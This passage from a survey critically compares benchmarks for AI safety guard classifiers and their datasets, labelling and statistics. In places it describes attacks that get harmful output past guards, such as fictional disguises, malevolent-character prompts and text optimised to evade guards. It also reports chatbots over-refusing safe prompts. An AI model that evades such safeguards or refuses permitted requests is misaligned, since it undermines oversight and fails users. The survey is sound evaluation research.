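| Anthropic red-team data | 38,961 conversations | 324 crowdworkers | Anthropic models | The attackers | 20 topic tags, on a sample | No harm label; about 35% of attacks rated successful |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,207 pairs | Anthropic red-team data, Safety-Prompts | Alpaca-7B | Over 70 crowdworkers | 14 | 57% |
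| BeaverTails-330k | 99,734 distinct pairs | The same two | Alpaca-7B | Over 70 crowdworkers | 14 | 55% |
| Aegis 1.0 | 26,541 examples | HH-RLHF | Mistral | 12 annotators | 13 main, 9 minor | 53% of the test portion, or 66% with ambiguous items |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 examples | HH-RLHF and three others | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B | 12 annotators and three language models | 12 main, 9 minor | 52% of human-labelled items, or 65% with ambiguous ones |

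BeaverTails and both versions of Aegis take at least some of their prompts from Anthropic's collection, as does Llama Guard's training data. Results on these three benchmarks are therefore less independent than they appear.

### HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests

Researchers who write prompts themselves can start from a list of harms, so coverage does not depend on what a crowd thinks of.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test for automated attacks on chatbots, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 language models. The benchmark is a set of harmful behaviours, meaning things a chatbot should refuse to do. An attack method is a way of finding a prompt that will make the chatbot comply. Developers testing a guard can skip the attack and submit the behaviour as a plain request.

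*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that HarmBench sorts behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and also into standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal groups. Contextual behaviours place the harmful aim inside a realistic story or personal situation, which makes them a harder test than a bare request. The copyright and multimodal groups are less suitable for testing guards, because a text-only guard cannot process images, and a guard whose policy does not cover copyright will lose recall for letting through requests that its policy allows.

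*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) has only 100 prompts. They cover five areas where nearly any chatbot should refuse: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Each area has 20 prompts, half of them questions and half instructions. One researcher drafted all the prompts, the others edited them over several rounds, and at least three people checked each final version. None came from an existing data set or a real user.

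Using a fixed number of prompts per area guarantees that severe harms appear, but 20 prompts give only a rough measurement. Even if the 20 were a random sample of such requests, a guard that flagged them all could miss up to about 14% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

SimpleSafetyTests also measures different things depending on whether the guard reads the prompts or chatbots' responses to them. Vidgen and colleagues gave the prompts to 15 chatbots, with and without an added safety instruction, and annotators judged 20% of the 3,000 responses unsafe. The team then tested five safety filters on responses. Perspective was 72% accurate and GPT-4 was 89% accurate. If those figures cover all 3,000 responses, a filter that never flagged anything would have been 80% accurate, better than Perspective.

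In the first Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues copied these two figures into a table beside results for their own guards, which they appear to have tested on the 100 prompts. The copied figures don't belong in that comparison. The remaining results are more useful because they include Llama Guard and two versions of it that the team trained further on Aegis data. The team trained the permissive version to treat "Needs Caution" as safe and the defensive version to treat it as unsafe.

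| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests, share flagged | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | OpenAI moderation set, area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 87% | 76 | 84.5 |
| Permissive version | 98% | 77 | 84.7 |
| Defensive version | 100% | 68 | 84.4 |

The defensive version has a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests and the lowest F1 on the OpenAI set, which also contains safe texts. The areas in the last column are almost identical, so the three guards are about equally good at ranking harmful texts above safe ones. The defensive version most likely just flags texts more readily, which doesn't lower its score on an all-harmful set such as SimpleSafetyTests or HarmBench.

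### XSTest

*XSTest* tests for the opposite mistake, refusing safe requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote it after noticing that some chatbots refused clearly safe questions that contained alarming words. They wrote 25 safe questions for each of ten types, using dictionaries and GPT-4 to help find suitable words and expressions. Some types rely on double meanings or figures of speech, such as asking where to buy a can of coke. Others cover violence in video games, definitions of crimes or dark historical events.

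The 200 unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones. For instance, replacing the Python process with a person turns a programming question into a request for help with murder. A guard that flags the word "kill" will flag both prompts, and one that ignores the word may flag neither. To classify both correctly, a guard has to use the rest of the sentence.

The contrast makes XSTest good at exposing reliance on keywords. In the XSTest paper's tests, Meta's Llama 2 chatbot with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game or a film, often after stating that the setting was fictional.

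The false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't estimate how often a guard will wrongly flag ordinary users' messages, because every safe prompt in the benchmark was deliberately written to look unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard flags 20% of such prompts and 1% of other safe messages, and that one safe message in 50 resembles an XSTest prompt. Its false-positive rate in use would be about 1.4%. The true rate will be far below the XSTest figure whenever such messages are rare and the guard seldom flags other safe ones.

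Some of the safe prompts are also unlikely to occur in real use. Röttger and colleagues concede that three of the ten types are contrived: real discrimination against nonsensical groups, nonsensical discrimination against real groups, and private details of fictional characters. These types make up 75 of the 250 safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 16 safe prompts, and 13 of them were about fictional characters' privacy. Without that type, its full refusal rate would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%.

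The unsafe half of XSTest is mainly meant to catch systems that accept everything. The paper warns that XSTest is not a comprehensive safety test, and that a good result on it does not show that a system is strong in general.

Guard developers also use the name XSTest for tests of responses. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, report F1 scores under that name for classifying chatbot answers. These scores measure how well a guard recognises harmful answers, so they cannot be compared with a false-positive rate on the 250 safe prompts.

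### How well elicited prompts stand in for real ones

Aegis 1.0 only partly supports the usual argument for elicited data, which is that it supplies harms too rare to study in logs. Of roughly 26,100 labels in its published breakdown, 190 (0.7%) are for suicide and self-harm, about 18 times the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. But a test set of 1,199 examples with the same mix would still have only about nine examples of suicide and self-harm, and about three of sexual content involving minors, which has 66 labels. Even after expanding the data, Ghosh and colleagues list threats and sexual content involving minors as categories that need more examples.

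When people try to elicit harm without assigned categories, they raise the overall share of harmful text much more reliably than they cover the worst kinds. Benchmarks with a quota for each harm cover those kinds better. A fifth of SimpleSafetyTests, for example, concerns suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, a far larger share than a random sample of chat traffic would contain.

Elicited attacks can also reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of texts misses. Anthropic's earlier tests with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete, had suggested that showing a model examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made it much less toxic. But when crowdworkers attacked the same kind of model in conversation, Ganguli and colleagues found that harmful output was no harder to elicit from it than from a model without those examples. They suggest that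 the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial. The finding concerns chatbots, but a guard model tested only on fixed texts could also perform worse against elicited attacks than its results suggest.

Critics of elicited data object that people who attack a chatbot for pay don't write like its users. Users usually want something from the answer, while crowdworkers want the chatbot to say anything bad so they can move on to the next paid conversation. The template attacks are the clearest evidence of this. This difference in motive also affects which topics come up. Nearly all the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat were sexual, while sexual content accounts for under 10% of the harm labels in Aegis 1.0. Part of that gap exists because Aegis counts criminal planning and privacy violations, which OpenAI's tool was not built to detect at the time, but this seems unlikely to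 explain so large a difference on its own.

Crowdworkers may resemble determined attackers even less. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Their instructions to workers had not mentioned code, and they think workers with more specialised knowledge might have tried it. In their own informal tests, they also got harmful output by asking a chatbot to play a malevolent character, but they did not find this kind of attack in the released data. Users of public chatbots, by contrast, shared jailbreaks without being asked, as the many copied texts in WildChat show.

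Ganguli and colleagues were not sure whether the crowdworkers had the expert knowledge needed to judge answers to some requests, such as those about weapons or drug synthesis. This matters less for an input guard, which only has to recognise the request. For an output guard, a confident but useless answer and a dangerous one may carry the same label.

The researchers who wrote their own prompts make no strong claim that the prompts are realistic. Vidgen and colleagues say that actual users may not often write prompts like those in SimpleSafetyTests, but argue that a chatbot that fails on blunt, extreme requests will probably fail on subtler ones too. That argument supports using the test to reject a bad guard, but it doesn't help in choosing between two guards that both flag nearly all 100 prompts, as the permissive and defensive versions of Llama Guard did.

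## Benchmarks generated by language models

Handwritten sets such as XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests have a few hundred prompts at most. A language model can write thousands on any harm its operator names. Developers usually list the harms they want to cover, have a model write requests for each, sometimes have it rewrite the requests to disguise their intent, remove duplicates and failed outputs, and attach labels.

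### WildGuardMix, step by step

WildGuardMix consists of the training set WildGuardTrain and the test set WildGuardTest. To make it, Rao and colleagues began with 13 kinds of harm, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. For each kind, they listed narrower topics by hand, such as body shaming. They gave GPT-4 one topic at a time, with a definition of the harm, and asked for three realistic requests that a chatbot should refuse. They then removed requests whose wording overlapped too much with others.

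GPT-4 also wrote the harmless prompts. Some imitate the ten types of safe question in XSTest, and others deal with sensitive subjects in an acceptable way.

All of these are plain prompts, which ask for something directly. The team turned many of them into adversarial prompts, which hide the request behind a disguise such as a fictional setting. The disguises use tactics that real users had tried in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool picked out potentially harmful messages from both, and GPT-4 separated each user's tactics from what the user wanted. The team drew two to seven tactics at random for each adversarial prompt. They disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that a guard could not learn to treat every elaborate prompt as an attack.

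This method brings some real behaviour into a generated data set, though not the disguises that were good enough to get past OpenAI's tool.

To generate the responses, the team gave the prompts to several chatbots with an added instruction to either comply or refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and the team reclassified items that had not turned out as intended.

WildGuardTrain also contains some prompts that people wrote.

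| Source of prompts in WildGuardTrain | Items | Share | Source of the prompt labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 75,380 | 86.9% | The intended label, checked by GPT-4 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF and red-team data | 9,491 | 10.9% | GPT-4 |
| Real chat logs | 1,888 | 2.2% | OpenAI's moderation tool |

Only 2,130 of the 9,491 prompts in the human-written part are harmful, and 6,000 of the 9,491 come from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. Half of the log prompts are harmful.

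### What WildGuardTest contains

All 1,725 prompt-response pairs in WildGuardTest come from the generated material, with no prompts taken directly from logs or human-written collections. They include plain and adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 413 | 490 | 903 |
| Adversarial | 341 | 455 | 796 |
| Total | 754 | 945 | 1,699 |

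The total is 26 short of 1,725, probably because the team dropped labels the annotators could not agree on. Another table in the paper lists 810 harmful and 946 harmless prompts, but these add up to 1,756, which is more than the whole test set, so the smaller counts are more plausible.

Guards perform very differently on WildGuardTest's plain and adversarial prompts. The original Llama Guard has an F1 of 70.5 on plain prompts and 32.6 on adversarial ones. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, beats the defensive guard from the first Aegis paper by almost 4 points on plain prompts but trails it by 28 on adversarial ones. A guard's overall score on the benchmark therefore depends partly on how many adversarial prompts its creators included.

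Three crowdworkers judged each prompt-response pair. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was harmful and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal. Rao and colleagues used the majority label, then ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked every item where it disagreed with the annotators.

That last check may have favoured GPT-4, because it could correct a label that GPT-4 disputed but not one that GPT-4 and the annotators had both got wrong. Guards trained on GPT-4's labels, including WildGuard, could benefit too. The size of this effect depends on how many labels the team changed, which the paper does not report.

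Still, people judged every item, which is unusual for generated data. The team paid annotators $4,305 in total, including qualification rounds and the label audit, so cost is a weak reason to leave generated prompts unchecked at this scale.

### GuardSet-X and prompts built from published rules

WildGuardMix uses its own list of harms, whereas *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that organisations had already published. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents covering eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. GPT-4o helped extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules from these documents.

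For each rule, language models with little or no safety training wrote examples that broke it. The team then used a prompt to turn these into safe examples on the same topic. They also varied the format among statements, questions, instructions and conversations. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, roughly balanced between safe and unsafe, and each item's label is based on whether it was generated to be safe or unsafe.

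GuardSet-X is also called Poly-Guard, which is easy to confuse with PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual guard model from another team. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on HaloGuard 2.0's predecessor, describes the guard PolyGuard as multilingual in one place and as a study of multiple policies in another. The second description fits GuardSet-X better.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards. On the rules taken from Instagram, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Even the hate-speech average is only slightly higher than the 0.667 a guard would get on balanced data by flagging everything, although the average includes some very weak guards.

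The authors attribute the difference between categories to gaps in what guards cover. This seems right for many categories, since a guard may have no rule against impersonation, for example. OpenAI's older text moderation tool has an F1 of zero in finance, law and code generation, while the smaller Granite Guardian reaches 90.4 in finance. These results matter to operators who need to enforce such rules, but as a general ranking of guards they mostly reflect whether a guard's policy includes those rules.

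Kang and colleagues also found that average precision on social media was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. They conclude that guards trade more misses for fewer false alarms. But on balanced data, a guard with those figures would flag about 20% of the safe items, which is a high rate for a guard that is supposed to avoid false alarms. Recall could also be low because the benchmark applies rules the guards were not built to enforce.

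GuardSet-X also rewrites some items, adding text optimised to get past a guard to unsafe items that five of the strongest guards had all flagged. Granite Guardian's larger version then missed 93% of them, while WildGuard missed 20%. WildGuard's training on adversarial prompts may explain its better result. The added text also makes these items less like the ordinary requests they started from, so scores with and without it should be reported separately.

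### Narrow phrasing and giveaway words

Prompts that a model writes freely tend to have tidy wording and a uniform style. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, this makes classifiers look more accurate than they would be on real traffic. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a way to train guards for custom policies, calls the same problem mode collapse, in which a model's outputs cluster around typical responses.

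Some of the generated prompts in WildGuardMix are odd. One harmful prompt is a request to write a response implying that everyone of a certain nationality is a workaholic, which reads more like a description of a harmful request than something a user would type. One harmless prompt is "Why is there controversy over granting castles the right to marry?" GPT-4 wrote it to imitate an XSTest category that Röttger and colleagues considered contrived, so the generated data has the same weakness as the handwritten set.

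A guard can exploit such habits without understanding the request. If a benchmark's harmful prompts usually name the crime, a guard that looks for the names of crimes will score well. Prompts written by people can have the same flaw. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found many overused giveaway words and near-duplicates in HarmBench and in AdvBench, another set widely used to test chatbots.

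Varying the source of the text should help. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models to generate training prompts for its guard. The BARRED team specified several dimensions along which examples should differ and sampled from each. The HaloGuard team modelled the style of generated prompts on real collections. These measures widen the range of wording, but none guarantees that it matches the range users produce.

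### Labels that record an instruction

When a benchmark labels each prompt according to the instruction used to generate it, the label can be wrong in either direction. A model asked to write a harmful request may produce one so vague or mild that a reasonable annotator would call it safe. A model asked to write a safe version of a harmful prompt may keep so much of the original that the result is still harmful. In both cases, a guard model that classifies the text correctly is marked wrong.

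Rao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much checking is needed. In a sample of 500 training items, GPT-4's labels matched the human vote 92% of the time for prompts, 82% for harmful responses, and 95% for refusals. GPT-4 assigned these labels after reading the text, so labels based on the instruction alone could well be worse.

An 8% error rate is large compared with the differences between leading guards. Suppose a balanced benchmark has 500 prompts labelled harmful and 500 labelled safe, and 40 labels in each group are wrong. A guard that never made a mistake would have an F1 of 92. A guard that shared some of the labeller's mistakes could score higher. The calculation assumes that the human vote is correct, which is a strong assumption given that the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

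The identity-misrepresentation result in GuardSet-X might be partly due to examples that do not clearly break the rule. Having people label a few hundred items in that category would help test this.

### Guards trained on the same kind of text

Many guard models are trained on data made in much the same way as the generated benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of more than 1.19 million items, some human-annotated and some generated. The Qwen Team divided its safety policy into fine categories and collected seed prompts for each. Language models then wrote more prompts from these seeds, a method called Self-Instruct. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which had an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set.

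The team also chose keywords for each category and told the models to use them. The keywords for explosives, for example, included the names of particular explosives. This produces more varied prompts than repeatedly asking for the same category. But the keywords then correlate with the unsafe label, unless the safe prompts contain them as often.

To discourage such shortcuts, the team generated safe and unsafe prompts with similar sentence structures, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This pair teaches the guard that "make" is not a sign of danger, but a guard could still tell the two prompts apart by the word "bomb". The pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* test understanding better because they keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary while changing the user's intent.

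A guard trained on generated prompts may do well on a generated benchmark even if it has never seen the test items, because it has learned the same style and the same list of harms. The WildGuard paper has some evidence of this. It reports the guard's F1 on prompts after several retraining runs, each of which left out one source of data.

| Training data left out | WildGuardTest | Average of five public benchmarks |
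|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Generated adversarial prompts | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Generated plain prompts | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Chat logs | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Human-written prompts | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Leaving out the chat logs, which made up 2.2% of the training data, hardly changed the score on WildGuardTest. It lowered the score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the public average. ToxicChat is the only one of the five public benchmarks sampled from real chat traffic. A developer who tested only on WildGuardTest would have concluded that the logs were almost useless.

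This does not prove that the style of real prompts made the difference, because the log data also included ordinary harmless requests and labels from OpenAI's tool, either of which may have helped on ToxicChat. Each row also appears to describe a single training run, so small differences may be noise, though a loss of 10 points from removing so little data is less likely to be.

Generated benchmarks can also become training data. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard on data from GuardSet-X, WildGuard and four other sets. They reported its results on WildGuardTest separately from its results on benchmarks whose categories were new to the guard.

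### The case for generating prompts

Generating prompts lets developers control how many cover each harm, but keeping the coverage even takes attention. WildGuardTest has between 22 and 31 adversarial prompts for each of its 13 named harms, while its count of plain prompts ranges from 9 for copyright to 57 for individuals' private information.

HaloGuard 1.0's training data covers 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has matching safe prompts with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or defensive security. Real logs would rarely contain such close matches. These pairs can show whether a guard can tell a harmful request from a similar safe one, and a balanced set has enough examples of both to estimate how often the guard misses harmful prompts and flags safe ones.

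Their guard also shows that generated training data can prepare a guard for tests that were not generated. The smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks, including ToxicChat and SimpleSafetyTests. The developers took care to imitate the style of real prompts, so the result is better evidence for careful generation than for generation in general.

A generated benchmark is also easy to replace once guards may have been trained on it, and replacing it could change their measured performance a great deal. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guards tested did worse on new prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The new prompts may also have been harder, however. Replacement works best with a different generator, because the same one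 may repeat the patterns of the old prompts.

Finally, people do not have to invent requests about abuse or self-harm themselves, though someone still has to read at least a sample of what the model generates.

However, a language model can cover every category on the developers' list and still omit a harm they never considered. Rao and colleagues partly avoided this by taking tactics from logs, but the harms still came from their own list.

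### Comparisons with human-written text

Recent comparisons give some evidence that simple generated prompts are easier for guard models. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard on GPT HateCheck, a set of model-written texts about hate. The two averaged an F1 of 0.92. On a collection of human-written, human-labelled posts, mostly from social media, they scored 0.77 and 0.74.

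The researchers also trained their own guard on a tenth of GPT HateCheck, and it performed about as well as the other two guards on the rest. This suggests that the generated texts have much in common.

The drop on human posts is harder to interpret because the posts came from ten data sets with different definitions of harm, and some labels look wrong. In one post labelled unsafe, the writer says only that they ate yellow snow as a child. Both guards classified it as safe, which was scored as an error. The comparison also used online posts rather than requests to a chatbot.

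*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tests three unnamed guards on three sets of texts about self-harm: human-written texts, plain queries generated by a model, and texts generated with the paper's own method, which starts from detailed topics and searches for relevant documents and groups of users.

| Guard | Human-written texts let through | Plain generated queries let through | NodeSyn queries let through |
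|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Guard B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| Guard C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

Guard C let through more of the human-written texts than Guards A and B did, but fewer of the plain generated queries. If every item really was harmful, its recall would be about 60% on the human-written texts and 98% on the generated queries. Guards A and B each had similar results on the two sets.

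The NodeSyn queries were the hardest for every guard. Rashid and colleagues take this as a sign that guards miss subtle harm. But they told the model to express the concerns of particular groups, including researchers and healthcare professionals, and did not ask it for harmful requests. Human reviewers checked that the queries were relevant to self-harm, but not whether they were unsafe. For example, a nurse's question about treating an injury would be relevant, but a guard should let it through.

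Chatbots also gave more unsafe answers to NodeSyn queries, 16% on average against 8% for the human-written texts. But an answer could count as unsafe for leaving out sources of help, so this does not establish that the queries themselves were harmful. The human-written texts came from work on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so some of the difference in the table between human and machine authors may be a difference between forum posts and chatbot requests.

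Each guard's scores on the two generated sets differ by 37 to 45 percentage points. Changing the instructions given to a generating model can therefore affect a guard's score as much as replacing human authors with a model, and in this comparison it usually had a larger effect.

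## Differences in content and wording between sources

Two benchmarks have a distribution mismatch if their items differ in kind. Their harmful items may cover different harms or express the same harms in different words, and their safe items may also differ.

Researchers can measure a mismatch with a transfer experiment, in which they train a classifier on one data set and test it on another. They can also compare the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A transfer experiment shows how much performance drops, but some of the drop may come from the labels, which usually differ between data sets as well. An embedding comparison uses only the texts, so it cannot show whether a difference affects a guard's performance.

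### Training on one source and testing on another

In 2023, Lin and colleagues used ToxicChat to test how well classifiers trained on older toxicity data work on chatbot prompts. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on each of six older data sets, on all six combined, and on the training half of ToxicChat. They reported the results as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
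|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Of the six training sets, ConvAbuse, a set of conversations with chatbots, transferred best, though its F1 had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. Combining all six gave a worse result than using ConvAbuse or RealToxicPrompts alone. The classifier trained on ToxiGen, a set of model-written statements about minority groups, caught 80% of jailbreaks, but mostly because it flagged so many prompts. On the human-labelled part of ToxicChat, it also flagged about a third of the safe prompts.

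Ready-made tools did no better. Of the four that Lin and colleagues tried, ToxDectRoBERTa had the highest F1, at 34.6. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 20.6 and Perspective scored 5.3.

Wording explains only part of these gaps. The classifier trained on ToxicChat had also learned how that dataset's annotators defined toxicity and how rarely they applied the label, while the older datasets used different definitions.

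A guard trained on ToxicChat also did poorly on other sources. Bassani and Sanchez found that ToxicChat-T5 had an F1 of 0.822 on ToxicChat but 0.448 on BeaverTails, and that it caught only 30% of HarmBench's requests. One possible reason is that it has only 0.74 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as most of the guards in the comparison. Its BeaverTails score may also be lower because guards have to judge chatbot answers there, while ToxicChat's labels are for prompts.

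ToxiGen HateBERT, an even smaller classifier with 0.11 billion parameters, scored 0.643 on BeaverTails. This does not rule out size as the explanation, because a guard that flagged every item there would score 0.71. ToxiGen HateBERT may flag more readily than ToxicChat-T5.

The same study has a better test of transfer in a larger model. MD-Judge is a 7-billion-parameter guard made by training the general-purpose model Mistral on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Bassani and Sanchez also ran Mistral without this training, once with its developers' moderation instructions and once with MD-Judge's policy.

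| Test set | Mistral, own instructions | Mistral, MD-Judge's policy | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (F1) | 0.415 | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| BeaverTails (F1) | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.887 |
| OpenAI moderation set (F1) | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| XSTest (F1) | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| HarmBench (recall) | 0.516 | 0.622 | 0.675 |
| Merged English prompts (F1) | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.861 |

For a guard of this size, training on a source seems to have helped mainly on that source. With the policy held constant, training added about 15 points on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training data MD-Judge had seen, but almost nothing on the merged prompts, and it slightly lowered the scores on XSTest and the OpenAI set. There are exceptions, such as a set of cybersecurity requests on which recall doubled from 0.367 to 0.739.

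Changing only the policy raised Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat by 26 points. A guard model can therefore do badly on a new source because its instructions don't match the benchmark's definition of harm, even if the wording isn't a problem.

### Leaving out one data set at a time

Most developers now train on a mixture of data sets, which might make a classifier less dependent on any one of them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this on 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents, and the benign ones include ordinary questions and emails. Fomin used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Probes are not typical guard models, but they also have to learn from a mixture of sources.

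When the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, as is usual, the probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. When Fomin instead left out one data set at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, the area fell to 0.912.

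The other underlying models had similar or larger drops, at 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The two larger models had smaller drops, but they also belong to different families, so size may not be the cause.

The averages don't show how widely results differed between data sets. The Llama probe caught 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench when Fomin left that data set out of training, compared with 90.8% for AdvBench. Among safe items, it wrongly flagged 17.4% of the emails from Enron, a former energy company, when it had not trained on them, but only 0.4% of the general questions in Dolly.

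A classifier can do well on the usual test by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the data sets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so the source of a prompt in those sets determines its label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained across five data sets that contain both kinds of prompt.

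Fomin also tried seven ways of making the probes rely less on the source, and none closed the gap. Removing the parts of the activations that best identified the source lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. This suggests that some of the information that identifies the source also helps identify harm.

The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may somewhat overstate the problem. Fomin pooled scores from separately trained classifiers, and if one tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled result is lower even when each ranks its own prompts well. Leaving out a data set can also remove nearly all examples of one type of attack, so the experiment tests new content as well as new wording.

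### Comparing texts by their embeddings

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to compare five data sets but does not test any guard models. The data sets are Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, AILuminate (from the industry group MLCommons) and a set from Gretel, a company that makes synthetic data.

The researchers used an embedding model, MiniLM, to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. They then used UMAP, a method designed to place similar texts close together on a two-dimensional map, and grouped the points on the map with the k-means clustering algorithm.

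To judge how distinct the groups were, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*.

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a point well inside a distinct cluster, 0 for a point on a border and negative for a point that fits another cluster better. The average for the chosen method was 0.470, which means the clusters were fairly distinct but overlapped.

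Bennion and colleagues chose six clusters after one selection method suggested five and another suggested six. To name the clusters, they gave GPT-4 four prompts from each and the list of harm categories from Aegis 2.0. The names cover hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, criminal planning and controlled substances. The researchers report that Gretel's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

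The result for WildGuardMix is surprising because self-harm is not among the dataset's four broad groups of harm. The self-harm cluster contains hundreds of prompts but was named from only four, so it may contain much else.

Prompt length may also have affected the clusters, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge. The median prompt is 55 to 136 characters long in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but more than 700 in WildGuardMix and Gretel's set. Embeddings can reflect a text's length and style as well as its subject, so two data sets about the same harm may still end up far apart.

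The silhouette score also depends on the UMAP projection. UMAP distorts distances, and the researchers compared several settings partly by how well they separated the clusters. The score of 0.470 therefore comes from a two-dimensional projection that favours separation, and the prompts may be less clearly separated in the original embeddings.

Even an accurate embedding distance would not show how well a guard will perform. The matched safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest should have similar embeddings, but a guard has to give them opposite labels. Blunt requests for a weapon and for a drug may have very different embeddings but be equally easy to flag. The study also cannot show how far benchmark prompts are from real use, because none of the five data sets is a sample of chatbot logs.

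Average similarity can also make data sets look more alike than they are. Fomin found an average embedding similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same data set and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. Although that difference looks modest, the classifier trained to recognise sources almost never confused them.

### Guards tested on a platform's own data

Public benchmarks may also differ from the material a particular company needs to moderate. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares guards' F1 scores on responses in public sets and in RobloxGuard-Eval, a benchmark built for Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. Staff collected the benchmark's 2,872 prompt-response pairs by attacking a language model, not from user traffic, and experts labelled the responses under Roblox's rules.

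| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 70.2 | 3.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84.4 | 75.4 | 15.1 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 23.6 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 86.4 | 80.1 | 25.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8 | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 73.1 | 66.3 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 79.6 |

Four of the guards had a lower F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval than the 47 they would have got by flagging every response. This is partly because Roblox prohibits things that most guards were not meant to catch. Of the 892 violations, 295 concern sensitive real-world events, political figures, profanity or attempts to direct users to other platforms. But a guard that missed all of these and made no other mistakes would still have an F1 of about 80. The lowest scores must also reflect mistakes in more familiar categories, where Roblox's rules may be stricter.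 Nandwana and colleagues mention dating as a topic that may be fine for adults but not for children.

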